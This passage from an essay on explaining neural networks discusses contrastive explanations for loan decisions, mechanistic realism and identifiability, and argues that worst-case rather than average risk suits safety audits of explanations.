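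Disclosure does not help people who don't know what else to ask. Räz observes that a contrast can exclude what most needs explaining. An applicant who asks what change to her data would have got her the loan takes the model for granted. It may be more important to ask why the bank uses this model rather than another, or why it lets a machine decide at all. A company has little reason to suggest these questions, so somebody else needs the power to ask them. The Court of Justice did something like this for CK by starting from what she needed to contest the decision.

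### What mechanistic realists can keep

A mechanistic realist holds that a network carries out one particular algorithm and that explaining the network means finding it. On this view, our purposes may affect how we present the explanation but not its content.

Méloux and colleagues do not ask realists to give this up, but they reply that anyone who wants the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out from its rivals. The realist therefore also has to ask whether the explanation is identifiable. Seeking the true algorithm is still a choice of questions, and a very demanding one, because it covers a wide range of interventions. The realist also has to limit what counts as an explanation, because Sutter and colleagues proved that almost any algorithm can pass every interchange test if the translation between algorithm and network is flexible enough.

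Realists are right that the network limits what anyone can truthfully say about it. The clerk, the applicant and the engineer may need different facts, but those facts cannot contradict one another, because the same weights determine the model's behaviour in every case. If two answers seem to conflict, either one is false or they answer different questions. "Removing h2 changes no decisions" and "h2 can produce 48 approvals" are both true of the loan model, because the second describes the model without h1. People who deny that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts can also accept this.

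### Whether some questions come first

The scheme ranks explanations but not the questions they answer. Some questions arguably still deserve priority, such as how a model will behave in unfamiliar conditions.

Part of the case is logical, since an explanation that perfectly answers a wide range of questions also perfectly answers any smaller set of them, but the reverse doesn't hold. The postcode rule is enough for both the manager and the applicant, while the income rule is enough only for the manager. This argument is weak for large networks, though, because explanations of them are never perfect, and a rough account made for one job may do that job better than a more general one.

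The consequences of a wrong answer are a better reason to choose one question over another. Misunderstanding a model that recommends films does little harm, but misunderstanding how a model controls a power station in an emergency could kill people who had no say in which questions its developers asked. The judgement that some consequences matter more than others can't be derived from a model's weights, but people can give good and bad reasons for it.

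The claim of objectivity is weakest for these questions. The framework of Méloux and colleagues assumes a fixed distribution of inputs, but nobody can say in advance how often a model will meet each kind of emergency. Their measure of risk is also an average, so it can be low even when an explanation misses a disaster. If an explanation correctly predicts what a model will do with 999,999 requests out of a million, but is wrong about the one where the model helps with an attack, its risk is only 0.000001.

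A safety auditor could instead look for the largest error within a stated range of conditions:

worst-case risk = the largest value of D(N(q), e(q)) for any question q in the range

The same explanation then has a risk of 1, the worst possible. The auditor still has to choose the range, and a company could press for a narrow one. But if the range is public, other people can look for dangerous conditions outside it, and finding just one would show that the range was too narrow.
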